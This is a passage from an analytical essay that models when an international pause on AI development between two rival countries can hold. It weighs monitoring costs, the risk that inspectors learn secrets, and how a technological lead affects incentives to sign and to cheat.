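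The less time they have, the more monitoring this takes. A country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. Other assumptions give other dates:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
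| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement still works at month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the 36-month pause would end before a country that started cheating then could catch up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement then needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring, though it could still start if monitoring cost half as much.

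Gan chose the value of survival, the value of control over the future and the cost of monitoring without data on any of them, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the level of the best human experts first, even if it waits out the full three years.

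The assumed danger also matters a great deal. In the scenario behind the model, one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Gan also took from the AI Futures Project. But the game that produces the dates in the table uses lower risks of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one cheats and 40% if both race.

A leader has to fear AI enough to accept what it loses by pausing, but if it fears AI too much, it cannot credibly threaten to resume the race. Under the scenario's own risks, racing would at first be so deadly that the leader would keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research makes the threat to race believable after about six months, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the threat is believable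 from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only about three days.

### What inspectors would learn

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, like salaries and equipment. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), describe a security risk. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a country is complying, but what they see may help its enemies attack or overtake it. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason states so rarely limit their arms, and they found the problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves this risk out.

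Inspections could reveal more secrets for AI than for missiles. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how to build a missile, but an inspector who reads the code for training a model learns how to train one. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak: about 67% if companies publish nearly everything, 47% if auditors release only edited reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors live inside sealed data centres and cannot communicate with anyone outside. Under the last arrangement, though, each government has to trust auditors it can hardly question. Banning large-scale AI research would create no new secrets, and governments could check a ban without reading anyone's code. The leader might therefore find it easier to admit inspectors under the stricter 2025 draft, which restricts most such research, than under Plan A.

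Adding even a moderate loss of secrets to Gan's main example shortens the agreement a lot. Suppose the leader loses secrets worth 0.5 through inspection, a third of what it gains from the pause. That leaves a gain of only 1 to offset the burden of monitoring, so the leader needs a catch-up time of at least 10.3 months, and the agreement fails before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the leader never joins. The real effect could be larger, because stolen secrets would also help the follower catch up faster.

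Treaty drafters and researchers are both trying to limit the secrets that inspections expose. *Article X*, the inspections section of a proposed treaty from If Anyone Builds It, would require the inspecting agency to protect state and commercial secrets. That would help against careless inspectors but not much against spies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects that research now could make verification cheaper and less revealing, but sees severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons.

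### Does a lead make a pause easier to accept?

A lead makes a pause easier to police. A leader with far more chips has more time to respond to cheating, so it can accept less monitoring and reveal fewer secrets. Finke adds that a leader further ahead could insist that the limits end only when AI was actually safer, instead of settling for a condition that is merely easy to check. Like Anthropic, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours a longer lead, on the grounds that it would give the leader time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

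But the same lead gives the country less reason to sign. It can get most of the first year's safety benefit by pausing alone, and it expects to do better than its rival in a race. This problem doesn't show up in Gan's main example because Gan assumes that a pause leaves each country with the share of power it would have had without one.

If a pause instead levels the two countries, as Plan A largely would, a leader that expected 70% of the power from a race would refuse it. Gan values survival at 1 and complete control at 4. With a 0.6 chance of survival and a development cost of 0.8, racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.7 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.48 to this leader. A pause is still worth 2.5, so the leader's gain from pausing falls from 1.5 to 1.02. The leader is also more tempted to cheat, so the monitoring needed to deter it would cost about 1.18, which is more than it would gain.

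A lead probably makes a pause easier to refuse, unless the leader is very afraid of its own systems or the pause lets it stay ahead. But China has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it behind. Waiting for the lead to disappear would make Washington more willing to agree, but it would also make the agreement harder to enforce. If China had as much computing power as the United States, even a country still six months ahead would have 4.4 months to detect cheating instead of 12.
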